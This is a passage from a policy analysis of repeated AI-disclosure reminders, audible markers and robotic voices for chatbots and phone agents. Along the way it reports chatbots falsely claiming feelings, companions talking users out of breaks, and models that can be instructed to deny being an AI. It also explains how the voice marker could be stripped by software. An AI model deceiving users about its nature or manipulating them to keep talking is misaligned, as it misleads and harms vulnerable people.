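Reminders also differ in what they tell people. An agent can disclose its identity ("I'm an AI"), its purpose ("I've been asked to offer you a more expensive policy"), its limits ("I don't have feelings, and I can't decide your claim") or the time spent talking ("We've been talking for an hour"). The laws combine these. New York's three-hour notice must also tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), and California's reminder to children comes with a suggestion to take a break.

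If the agent speaks the reminder, it comes in the same warm tone as everything else the agent says, and the caller may miss it. A second, plainer voice would probably stand out more, since Vance and colleagues found that habituation to routine notices carries over less to a warning that looks different. The company could also run that voice on a separate timer, so that the agent's persona couldn't suppress it. But a caller who hears a new voice may think that someone has joined the call.

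### The arithmetic of intervals

How much of a conversation a reminder covers depends on how long people keep it in mind, which nobody has measured. If, for illustration, people keep a notice in mind for five minutes, one opening notice covers 5 minutes of a 30-minute call, or 17 per cent, while notices at minutes 0, 10 and 20 cover 15 minutes, or 50 per cent. A rule requiring reminders every three hours adds nothing to a call that short.

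The table shows how much these figures depend on the assumption. In each case the call lasts 30 minutes and the agent offers a policy at minute 25.

| Notices at minute | Share of call covered if a notice lasts 2 minutes | If it lasts 5 minutes | If it lasts 10 minutes | Does a notice cover the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 17% | 33% | No |
| 0, 10 and 20 | 20% | 50% | 100% | Only if it lasts more than 5 minutes |
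| 0 and 24 | 13% | 33% | 53% | Yes |

Two notices, the second just before the offer, cover less of the call than three evenly spaced ones but protect the caller better when she has to decide. The share of the call covered is therefore a poor target for an insurance line, where only a few minutes carry much risk. It is a better target when the concern is dependence, which builds up without a single decisive moment.

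Notices at the legally required intervals cover very little of a long session. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours in New York gets a notice at the start and another at hour three. If each notice covers five minutes, the two cover 10 of the 240 minutes, or 4 per cent. Hourly notices would cover 8 per cent, and covering half the session would take 24 notices.

Those 24 notices would take just over a minute in total, since "Just a reminder that I'm an AI assistant" lasts about three seconds at the speed of the video agents that Barrington and colleagues recorded. The difficulty is habituation. In three such sessions the user would hear 72 notices, about as many warnings as the average student saw in the three-week app-store study. By the end of that study, the unchanging warning had lost much of its effect. If spoken reminders lose their effect in the same way, each new one would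 work for less than five minutes.

### The case for reminders

Supporters of repeated reminders think that people gradually start treating an AI as a person, and that a reminder can counter this. The best indirect evidence is Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, whose analysis suggested that the chatbot affected participants' relationships with family and friends because participants saw it as human. If so, making the chatbot seem less human should weaken its influence. But the researchers didn't vary how human it seemed, so the causal order is inferred, and they didn't test whether a reminder would change that impression.

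Several experts recommend reminders anyway. The American Psychological Association encourages developers to build them in, in a health advisory. Researchers who study chatbot addiction, quoted by Neuroscience News, say reminders within the chat are one design change that could help. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) recommends replacing one-time disclosures with frequent reminders when conversations turn emotionally sensitive.

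Megan Garcia's teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. Speaking in support of California's companion chatbot bill, she said that the chatbot "never broke character" and never told him it was an AI, StateScoop reported. According to her lawsuit, Tech Policy Press notes, the app did display a line in small text at the time telling users that everything the characters said was made up. The lawsuit also alleges that the chatbot told him it loved him. A reminder from the character itself would at least have removed the contradiction between the notice on the screen and the messages in the chat, though nobody can know whether it would have helped him.

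Ordinary chatbots also produce messages that work against a disclosure. In the chats collected for *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who sought emotional support from AI, twelve participants received repeated assurances such as "I'll always be here for you whenever you want to chat". Eight received messages in which the chatbot claimed to have a presence or feelings, such as "I feel this in my bones". One notice every three hours is unlikely to outweigh messages like these. That could justify more reminders, but it is a better reason for developers to stop their models from making such claims.

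### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University have made the fullest case against mandatory reminders in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Can Be Risky*, published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2026. It is a three-page opinion paper, so its argument depends on the studies it cites. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but dispute the assumption that reminders will protect people "who knowingly seek out a chatbot", as Laestadius put it in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

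Laestadius and a co-author argue that people who become attached to chatbots already know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing doesn't prevent the attachment. This is their best-supported claim. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that Replika users in the pair's earlier study formed long friendships and romances while fully aware that it was an AI. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) also doubts that disclosure alone will change the experience of people who know they are talking to code. These studies show that people can know a companion is an AI and still love it, but not what would happen if something kept reminding them during the conversation.

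Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could deepen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that the listener isn't human might encourage users to confide more. Although they support disclosure, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) say in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* that knowing a chatbot isn't human can increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people.

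Direct comparisons mostly don't support the argument that reminding people they are talking to an AI would make them say more. In the small text experiment that Dolan described, people wrote longer answers to the partner introduced as human. In Xu and colleagues' study, disclosure made little difference to what truck drivers told a voice bot. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites a paper by Tabea Kleinert and colleagues which found that AI was better than humans at establishing closeness in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. All of these studies tested what people were told at the start. A reminder might affect someone halfway through a confession differently, but the claim that it would make them say more is speculative at present.

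Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about distress. Some people get comfort from a chatbot but are sad to know that it isn't human. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, the participant who was sad to be venting to an AI had just been talking about possibly losing her boyfriend. Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies chatbots, predicted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) that reminders of "something that I already know" would make him lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst case, a reminder that the companion isn't part of this reality could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who feels they have nobody else.

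The evidence for that last step is thin, though the stakes justify taking it seriously. In the pair's Replika research, some users described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved erratically, which shows that breaking the illusion can hurt people badly. But the cause there was a malfunction, and a companion that suddenly turns strange may well be more upsetting than a short sentence the user has learned to expect. The finding also supports having a separate voice deliver the reminder, so that the companion's personality doesn't seem to change.

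The claim that reminders do nothing is in some tension with the claim that they distress people. If a reminder upsets a user who already knew they were talking to an AI, it must have brought that fact back to mind, as supporters of reminders intend. Both claims can be true only if having the fact in mind makes people sadder without making them less attached. The disagreement is mostly about whether this happens, and nobody has tested it.

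No legislator seems to have responded to the paper directly. California had narrowed its own rule before the paper came out. An early version of SB 243 required reminders every three hours for every user, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the law as passed requires them only for known minors. A follow-up bill by SB 243's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, called for usage reminders, risk prompts suited to a child's age, and default time limits that only a parent could change, according to a California Legislature analysis. California lawmakers seem to be adding reminders about use to the identity reminder, at least for children.

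Researchers who agree that reminders at fixed intervals are crude still disagree about when to give them. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to do harm in those conversations, and want research on when to pause them. Both have a point, because the people who could benefit most from reminders may also be the most at risk of harm from them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* finds that the emotional risks of chatbots are greater for people who rely on them heavily and lack human support.

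### What the nearest experiments found

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* also reports the closest text-based experiment. Forty-six people, only two of whom regularly used an AI companion, had a short chat with one called Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie simulated warmth "without any mind or emotion behind it", and the other half read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions. Everyone knew Jackie was an AI, so the experiment tested a single statement about its limits, not an identity disclosure.

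People who had read the "mindless" version thought Jackie had less potential for companionship that involves feeling connected, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The two groups gave similar ratings of its potential to help them grow. By the end of the study, they didn't differ significantly in whether they described Jackie as a warm entity or as a program engineered to generate text. The description's effect may have worn off during the chat, or people may never have taken the description in. The paper questions what repeated reminders would achieve when people are already sceptical, and warns that they could spoil support that someone finds meaningful. But the sceptics in this experiment were newcomers, while the companion laws are mainly meant for people who have been talking to a chatbot for months.

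In a much larger 2015 study, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages across 1.6 million slot-machine sessions on a real online gambling site. Both messages appeared after a player had played 1,000 games in a row. The simple one gave the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue, and 0.67 per cent of the players who saw it stopped. The other added that few people play that many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise during a session, and that taking a break often helps. It led 1.39 per cent of the players who saw it to stop.

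Better wording therefore doubled the effect, but about 986 of every 1,000 players still carried on. People who play 1,000 games without a pause are unusually hard to stop, so a break prompt might work better on an ordinary user after an hour of chat. A spoken reminder might work less well, though, because a caller can talk through it, whereas a pop-up interrupts the game until the player responds.

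A companion can also talk the user out of the break. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, said of her companion, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me." When another participant was leaving for school, his companion asked to hear that night how his day had gone. A law requiring break prompts probably won't achieve much if the companion can follow the prompt with a question like that.

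Interruptions also fail when they come at a bad moment. Users of the phone walking coach in *SmartWalkCoach* (2026) said they ignored its prompts in noisy places or while crossing the street. *SmartWalkCoach* recommends a few well-timed prompts, and fewer still for people who keep ignoring them. A voice agent could time its reminder well by waiting until the caller has found the doctor's letter. But giving fewer reminders to callers who don't react would be a mistake for a disclosure, since they may not have taken it in.

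### Unaware callers

The case for a reminder is fairly strong for someone who phoned expecting a clerk. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objections concern people who chose to use a chatbot. The insurer's caller didn't choose one, and remembering that the voice is an AI wouldn't deprive her of a companion.

A reminder gives callers a second chance to hear a disclosure they may have missed. If 90 per cent of callers take in the opening notice, which is only a guess, and half of the rest take in a reminder, the total rises to 95 per cent. That is 50 more informed people in every thousand, although some of them would have realised from listening that they were talking to an AI. The share is set at only half because people often miss both notices for the same reason, such as poor hearing or a vague phrase like "virtual assistant". A reminder can also inform someone who takes over the phone partway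 through the call.

A reminder at minute 24 will probably not make the caller much harder to persuade. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's text experiment, a banner that stayed in view throughout the chat left persuasion unchanged, though even without the banner, nearly all participants would have known they were talking to an AI. But the reminder could also offer a human, as in "I'm an AI. Would you like to talk to a person about next year's cover?" If the caller missed the opening notice, she may feel tricked when she learns so late that she has been confiding in an AI, which is a reason to add an earlier reminder, before she starts talking about her father's collapse.

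### Knowing users

Someone who opened a companion app on purpose learns almost nothing from being told again that it is an AI. We don't yet know whether the reminder makes that fact more salient to her, or whether that does her any good. Until someone tests this, frequent reminders during emotional conversations are hard to justify for adults who already know they are talking to an AI. Answering truthfully when asked is much easier to defend. Laestadius herself says that a chatbot should never lie about being an AI.

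Reminders of purpose have better evidence, because disclosing a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The agent can also remind people of their own purpose. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a Facebook extension that asks people why they are opening the site, then periodically shows them their answer in a reminder that grows until they dismiss it. On the insurance line, the agent might say, "You called about a claim, and we've finished it. Do you want to hear about next year's policy, or stop here?" The paper also lists an online community that repeatedly reminds members not to post anything that could identify them. Similarly, an agent could tell the caller that her claim doesn't need the diagnosis.

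Reminders of a chatbot's limits are the most delicate. Laestadius notes that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient, and the reminder "I'm an AI" doesn't address that feeling. Frei and Sparzynski favour telling users outright that companions lack consciousness and can't return their feelings, and they cite a North Carolina bill that would have required this disclosure and users' consent. Telling people this when they sign up seems safer than interrupting them while they are confiding in the chatbot.

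A reminder of time spent doesn't require the user to think about what her companion is, so it avoids most of the distress objection, but the gambling figures suggest that its effect would be small. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, advises lawmakers against relying on warning labels or regulating time limits, and prefers controls that let parents set the limits (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). Parental controls may suit many families, but they don't help lonely adults.

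Laestadius says the companies hold the data that could settle these questions, since researchers can't easily recruit people in emotional crisis for a laboratory study. Under new state laws, Washington will require reminders every three hours for adult companion users from January 2027, while neighbouring Oregon, by MultiState's account, will require them only for minors. A company could compare adults in the two states whose sessions pass three hours, looking at how soon they stop, whether they return the next day and how often their messages show distress. Laestadius would want the company to commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

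## Whether an audible marker could replace words

A spoken reminder interrupts the conversation, and anyone who joins the call just after it misses it. An audible marker that ran through the whole call would avoid both problems. If a woman handed the phone to her husband at minute 12, he would hear the marker too, and it would still be playing when the AI offered a new policy at minute 25. The marker can also stop when the AI passes the call to a human clerk, whereas an opening disclosure would be out of date and nothing would correct it.

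The main drawback of an audible marker is that listeners have to know what it means. Most people who hear "I'm an AI assistant" understand it, but a beep could mean almost anything. People also stop noticing sounds that don't change, such as the hum of a fridge, so a marker that lasts for the whole call may not keep reminding the caller that they are talking to an AI.

### What the sound could be

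A recurring tone is a beep that repeats every few seconds while the AI is on the line. An earcon, the audio counterpart of an icon, is a short sound with a fixed meaning, like a phone's chime for a new message. An agent could play one when it starts speaking, after a transfer and just before it offers a policy. An audibly synthetic voice marks every word the AI speaks.

The mildest option is to leave out the breaths, hesitations and murmurs that make a synthetic voice sound human. This may be worth doing anyway, since adding them made truck drivers in Xu, Dai and Yan's experiment more interested in a load. But their absence is too ambiguous to serve as a marker, because clerks reading from a script don't say "um" much either, and listeners in the phishing study often mistook human voices for AI.

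Many companies will also put an inaudible watermark in their synthetic speech, because the AI Act requires marks that software can read. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), providers following the EU's voluntary code should mark most content with both signed data attached to the file and a watermark embedded in the sound. Providers must also offer a detection tool, normally for free.

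DLA Piper compares the code to the hallmarks on silver and remarks that a mark that "survives but cannot be read is useless". The insurer's caller would learn nothing from these marks just by listening. An ordinary phone call carries only sound, so the attached data would never reach her. To check for a watermark, she would have to record the agent, send the recording to the right company's tool and wait for the result while the agent kept talking.

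### The beep on recorded calls

For decades, American telephone users heard a recurring tone that warned them about recording, not about talking to a machine. According to the FCC (2013), telephone companies' terms of service once barred customers from using recording devices, but demand for recorders grew during the Second World War. The FCC opened an inquiry in 1945 and in 1947 set conditions for their use, including a warning tone. *Telephone Perfects Recording Unit*, a newspaper notice printed soon after the change, told readers to listen for "a sort of gentle 'beep'" about every fifteen seconds.

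The California Public Utilities Commission's *Rules and Regulations Concerning the Privacy of Telephone Communications* (1983) required each beep to last a fifth of a second and to sound every 12 to 18 seconds, at the volume of ordinary talk. Its pitch was 1,400 hertz, about the top note of the Queen of the Night's aria. Telephone directories had to explain what the beep meant.

At one beep every 15 seconds, the insurer's caller would hear 100 beeps in twenty-five minutes, taking up 20 seconds in total. Her husband would hear one within 18 seconds of taking the phone, and the offer of a new policy would come no more than 18 seconds after a beep. On coverage alone, this is much better than any reminder rule now in force. But 100 identical beeps in one call could easily lead to habituation, as the unchanging warnings did in the app-store study.

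It is much less certain whether people understood the beep. In 1975 Sylvia Teitelbaum complained that General Telephone Company of California was monitoring customers' calls, and said nobody could tell the beep from other interference on its lines. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 85451* (1976) rejected this argument because interference is generally continuous and the beep is intermittent. That is a reasonable point about the sound, but the commission cited no test with listeners, and a caller can hear a beep clearly without knowing what it is for.

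The company's own figures don't show whether customers noticed the beep or understood it. The company recorded about 100 calls a month at each of its 32 business offices. Staff could switch off the recorder if a customer objected, and did so on 1 to 2 per cent of calls, or about 32 to 64 a month across all the offices. The other customers may have heard the beep and not minded, or not known what it meant, or not noticed it.

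Enforcement was patchy too. The beep rule bound customers through the telephone companies' terms of service, but it didn't literally apply to the companies. In the FCC's *Amendment of Part 64 of the Commission's Rules* (1967), which proposed to close that gap, Commissioner Kenneth Cox described a group of more than 30 companies with 6.6 million telephones that recorded calls with the public without a beep. Cox thought people should get "automatic and continuing notice". Commissioner Lee Loevinger dissented, calling the proposal futile because it wouldn't affect the many private users of recorders, among whom any abuse was more likely.

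The repeated beep later became optional, and by 2005 a company could instead get everyone's consent or give a spoken notice at the start of the call (FCC, *Recording of telephone conversations with telephone companies*, 2005). The FCC stopped enforcing the rule in 2013 and deleted it in *Modernizing Common Carrier Rules* (2017). It reasoned that other federal and state laws covered recording more fully and that telephone companies needn't follow stricter rules than other businesses, but did not conclude that the beep had failed to inform people.

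California kept its own rule, and AT&T (2025) still tells customers there that a beep every 15 seconds is one lawful way to record a call. For its own calls, AT&T uses a recorded announcement at the start, after which anyone who stays on the line has consented. The FCC noted in 2013 that businesses routinely make such announcements. A company choosing between a beep and a spoken sentence to disclose AI would probably also choose the sentence at the start.

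Anyone who recognises a regular beep on a customer-service line is likely to think the company is recording the call, which it may well be. A tone that identifies an AI would therefore have to sound different, and the public would have to learn what each one means.

### China's rhythm and Europe's disclaimers

China already lets companies label synthetic audio without words. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a voice prompt, a rhythm or another sign at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of the audio. Under a mandatory national standard that took effect on 1 September 2025, a company can either say at a normal speaking rate that AI generated the audio or play the rhythm short-long-short-short, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national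 standards on AI generated content labeling*.

That rhythm is Morse code for "AI". Few callers will know this, and those who know Morse may hear the letter L, which has the same four signals without the longer gap after the second. The rhythm also saves little time. If a short signal lasts a tenth of a second, the whole pattern takes 1.1 seconds with standard Morse spacing, while "I'm an AI assistant" takes about 1.5 seconds. Its advantage is that it works in any language once people have learned it. The standard's audio clause requires the rhythm to be clear and distinguishable, but it doesn't set the pitch or volume, or require anyone to explain the meaning the way California's directories did.

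How often a caller would hear the signal depends on what the standard means by "a round of interaction". For voice assistants and automated customer service, it treats the beginning and end of a round as the beginning and end of the audio. If a round is one question and its answer, a caller might hear about 50 signals in a twenty-five-minute call. If it is the whole call, one signal is enough, and the wording would let a company play it only at the end, when the caller would learn that she had been talking to an AI after she had already accepted the policy.

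The EU considered an audible marker but appears to have settled on spoken words. In December 2025, in the first draft of its code of practice (European Commission, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati dall'intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), the drafters asked for ideas about an audio-only version of a common icon. The final text of 10 June 2026 requires audio to carry a spoken disclaimer in plain language, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. Tests of the visual icon also support using words. Labels with clear text did better than icons alone, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, and a tone without words is the audio equivalent of an icon alone.

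Accounts of the code differ on whether the disclaimer must be repeated. eWeek and Dignited report repeated reminders in longer audio, whereas DLA Piper describes a disclaimer at the start for audio and mentions repetition only for video. Repetition is more likely, because a March 2026 draft from the European Commission explicitly called for it. The draft specified one disclaimer for audio shorter than 30 seconds. For longer formats, including AI-generated phone calls, it specified disclaimers at the beginning, at suitable points in the middle and at the end.

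But these rules mostly don't apply to the insurer. The code is voluntary, and its labelling section covers deepfakes and some published text, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that automated telephone systems come under the Commission's separate Guidelines. In the final Guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, the Commission doesn't accept tones as sufficient on their own. The insurer's agent could arguably fall under both the code and the Guidelines if it spoke in the cloned voice of a famous actor, for example.

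Someone who listens to a long deepfake podcast from a company that follows the code should hear several disclaimers, although no one can ask her for anything during it. Somewhat oddly, someone in a live conversation that ends in a sale has a binding right only to the first notice, and any reminders depend on whether the provider follows the Guidelines' advice.

### Making AI sound like a robot

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), first published in IEEE Spectrum, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI use a ring modulator, the old studio effect that produced the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*. They argue that it needs little computing power, works in real time and in any language, and marks even a one-second clip. They suggest a standard frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 per cent.

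A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a low, steady wave. Schneier and Raghavan's milder sample uses 30 hertz at 25 per cent. If that means mixing one part of the multiplied sound with three parts of the original, the formula is

output = voice × (0.75 + 0.25 × sin(2π × 30 × t)),

where t is the time in seconds. The sine wave swings between −1 and 1 thirty times a second, so the volume flutters between half and full at the same rate. The flutter also adds new tones. A part of the voice at 200 hertz comes out at three-quarters of its strength, with fainter tones at 170 and 230 hertz, each an eighth as strong as the original. The overtones of a natural voice lie at whole-number multiples of its pitch. These extra tones don't, which is why the result sounds metallic.

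Most people have heard robots speak like this in films and on television, so they should recognize the effect more easily than a beep. Schneier and Raghavan expect that "People will catch on quickly", and say that the effect doesn't make speech harder to understand. Their essay includes sound samples but no listening tests for either claim.

Some readers who played the samples on Schneier's blog disagreed. One, whose hearing is slightly impaired, found the stronger sample "almost too garbled to understand". Another stopped listening because it hurt through headphones. Several said the voices sounded like over-compressed audio or a failing video call, not like robots. These are a few self-selected comments, but they are hard to dismiss for phone calls, because callers are used to poor sound and will blame the connection. Teitelbaum made the same complaint about the beep.

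The company could strengthen the effect until nobody mistakes it for a bad line, but that would make words hardest to catch for people with hearing loss, many of whom are older and depend on the phone. Someone who misses the word "excluded" in a description of her policy is worse off than someone who forgets she is talking to an AI. Some people can't hear any audible marker. For them, the March draft of the EU code suggested a vibration before the audio plays, on devices that allow it.

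A robotic voice could also mislead callers about who is speaking. One of Schneier's readers raised the case of an AI translating for a human who doesn't speak the language. People who have lost their speech may talk through a synthesiser. If either voice sounded robotic, listeners would reasonably conclude that no person was there.

Companies have a commercial reason to resist an audible marker, because a human-sounding voice seems to sell more, as the truck drivers showed, and customers may prefer it. A company that adopted the effect alone could lose business to its competitors, so a voluntary standard would probably fail. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among companies that obey the law. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *What should the norms around AI voices be*, one commenter wants the law to go further and ban any identifiable attempt to make people see a machine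 as human. That would be hard to enforce against a voice that is merely pleasant.

Schneier and Raghavan don't expect scammers to comply, but they argue that most AI speech will come from the major companies' voice services and that a standard for those is worth having. A single instruction can make a language model deny being an AI, but if a voice service added the modulation after the model produced its speech, no instruction to the model could remove it.

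A scammer who controls the sound before it enters the phone line can still remove the effect. The multiplier in the formula above never falls below 0.5, so software that is given the frequency and finds the timing can divide the output by the same wave and recover the original voice almost exactly. The multiplier reaches zero only at a strength of 50 per cent or more, which would sound harsher than either of Schneier and Raghavan's samples. Scammers would know the frequency, because every system would use the same one so that people could learn the sound. Most wouldn't bother to remove the effect, because they could use a freely available model that never had it.

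Robotic voices would have the same side effect as spoken notices. Once people expected them, a natural voice would become more convincing. For example, a grandmother who had learned that AI sounds robotic would have more reason to believe a clone of her grandson's voice.

### What the sound might change

A disclosure in words tells the caller that they are talking to an AI, but the voice sounds as warm as before. A robotic voice might work more directly, by removing some of the cues that lead people to respond to a machine as if it were a person. This is the best reason to prefer it to a beep, because the effect wouldn't depend on the caller thinking about AI at minute 25. Heyselaar's finding that people no longer treat a plain desktop computer politely is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the social response weakens when a machine seems familiar and machine-like.

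The closest voice studies give mixed support for an audible marker. Xu, Dai and Yan's plain-speaking bot drew less interest than the human-sounding one, so a less human manner seems to persuade less. But in the ChatGPT studies by Fang's and Phang's teams, people who used plainer or less lifelike voices showed no less dependence or emotional talk. All these voices were meant to sound reasonably human, and none of the researchers added a deliberately robotic effect.

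The helpline experiment described earlier could test the markers with three more groups, all of which would hear the opening disclosure. One would talk to a robotic voice. Another would hear the natural voice with a distortion that was just as tiring to listen to but sounded like a bad phone line. Without that group, the researchers couldn't tell whether people bought less because the voice reminded them of a machine or because they wanted to get off the phone. The last group would hear a beep every 15 seconds, which the agent would explain at the start. With 200 callers per group, the voice layer would cost $750 and paying the callers would cost about $7,000.

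A study could test whether callers learn what the beep means by having some of those who heard it phone again a week later and get the beep without the explanation. Callers who had learned the meaning should be able to say afterwards that they had spoken to an AI. Some callers would recognise the AI anyway, so the study would need a comparison group that had never heard the explanation.

Until someone runs such a test, the table below rests partly on judgement.

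| Marker | Understood without training | Lasts through the call | Cost to the user | Hard to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring tone | No; callers may think it signals recording or a fault | Yes, but people may tune it out | Small: about 100 short beeps in 25 minutes | No |
| Earcon | No | Only when it plays | Very small | No |
| Robotic voice | Partly; a mild effect can sound like a bad line | Yes, in every word, but people may get used to it | Largest, especially with hearing loss | Harder to switch off by instruction; easy to undo with software |
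| Speech without fillers and breaths | No | Yes, but few would notice | Almost none | No |
| Spoken notice | Yes, if it is clear and in the caller's language | No, about two seconds | A few seconds | No; one instruction may suppress it |

A sound and a sentence could work better together than either would alone. The agent could open with "I'm an AI assistant, and you'll hear this sound while you're talking to me", followed by a soft two-note chime. That takes about five seconds and explains what the chime means. The agent could then play the chime just before it asks for the diagnosis or offers the policy, which would interrupt much less than a spoken reminder. The husband who takes the phone at minute 12 would still need the sentence, because he wouldn't know what the chime means.
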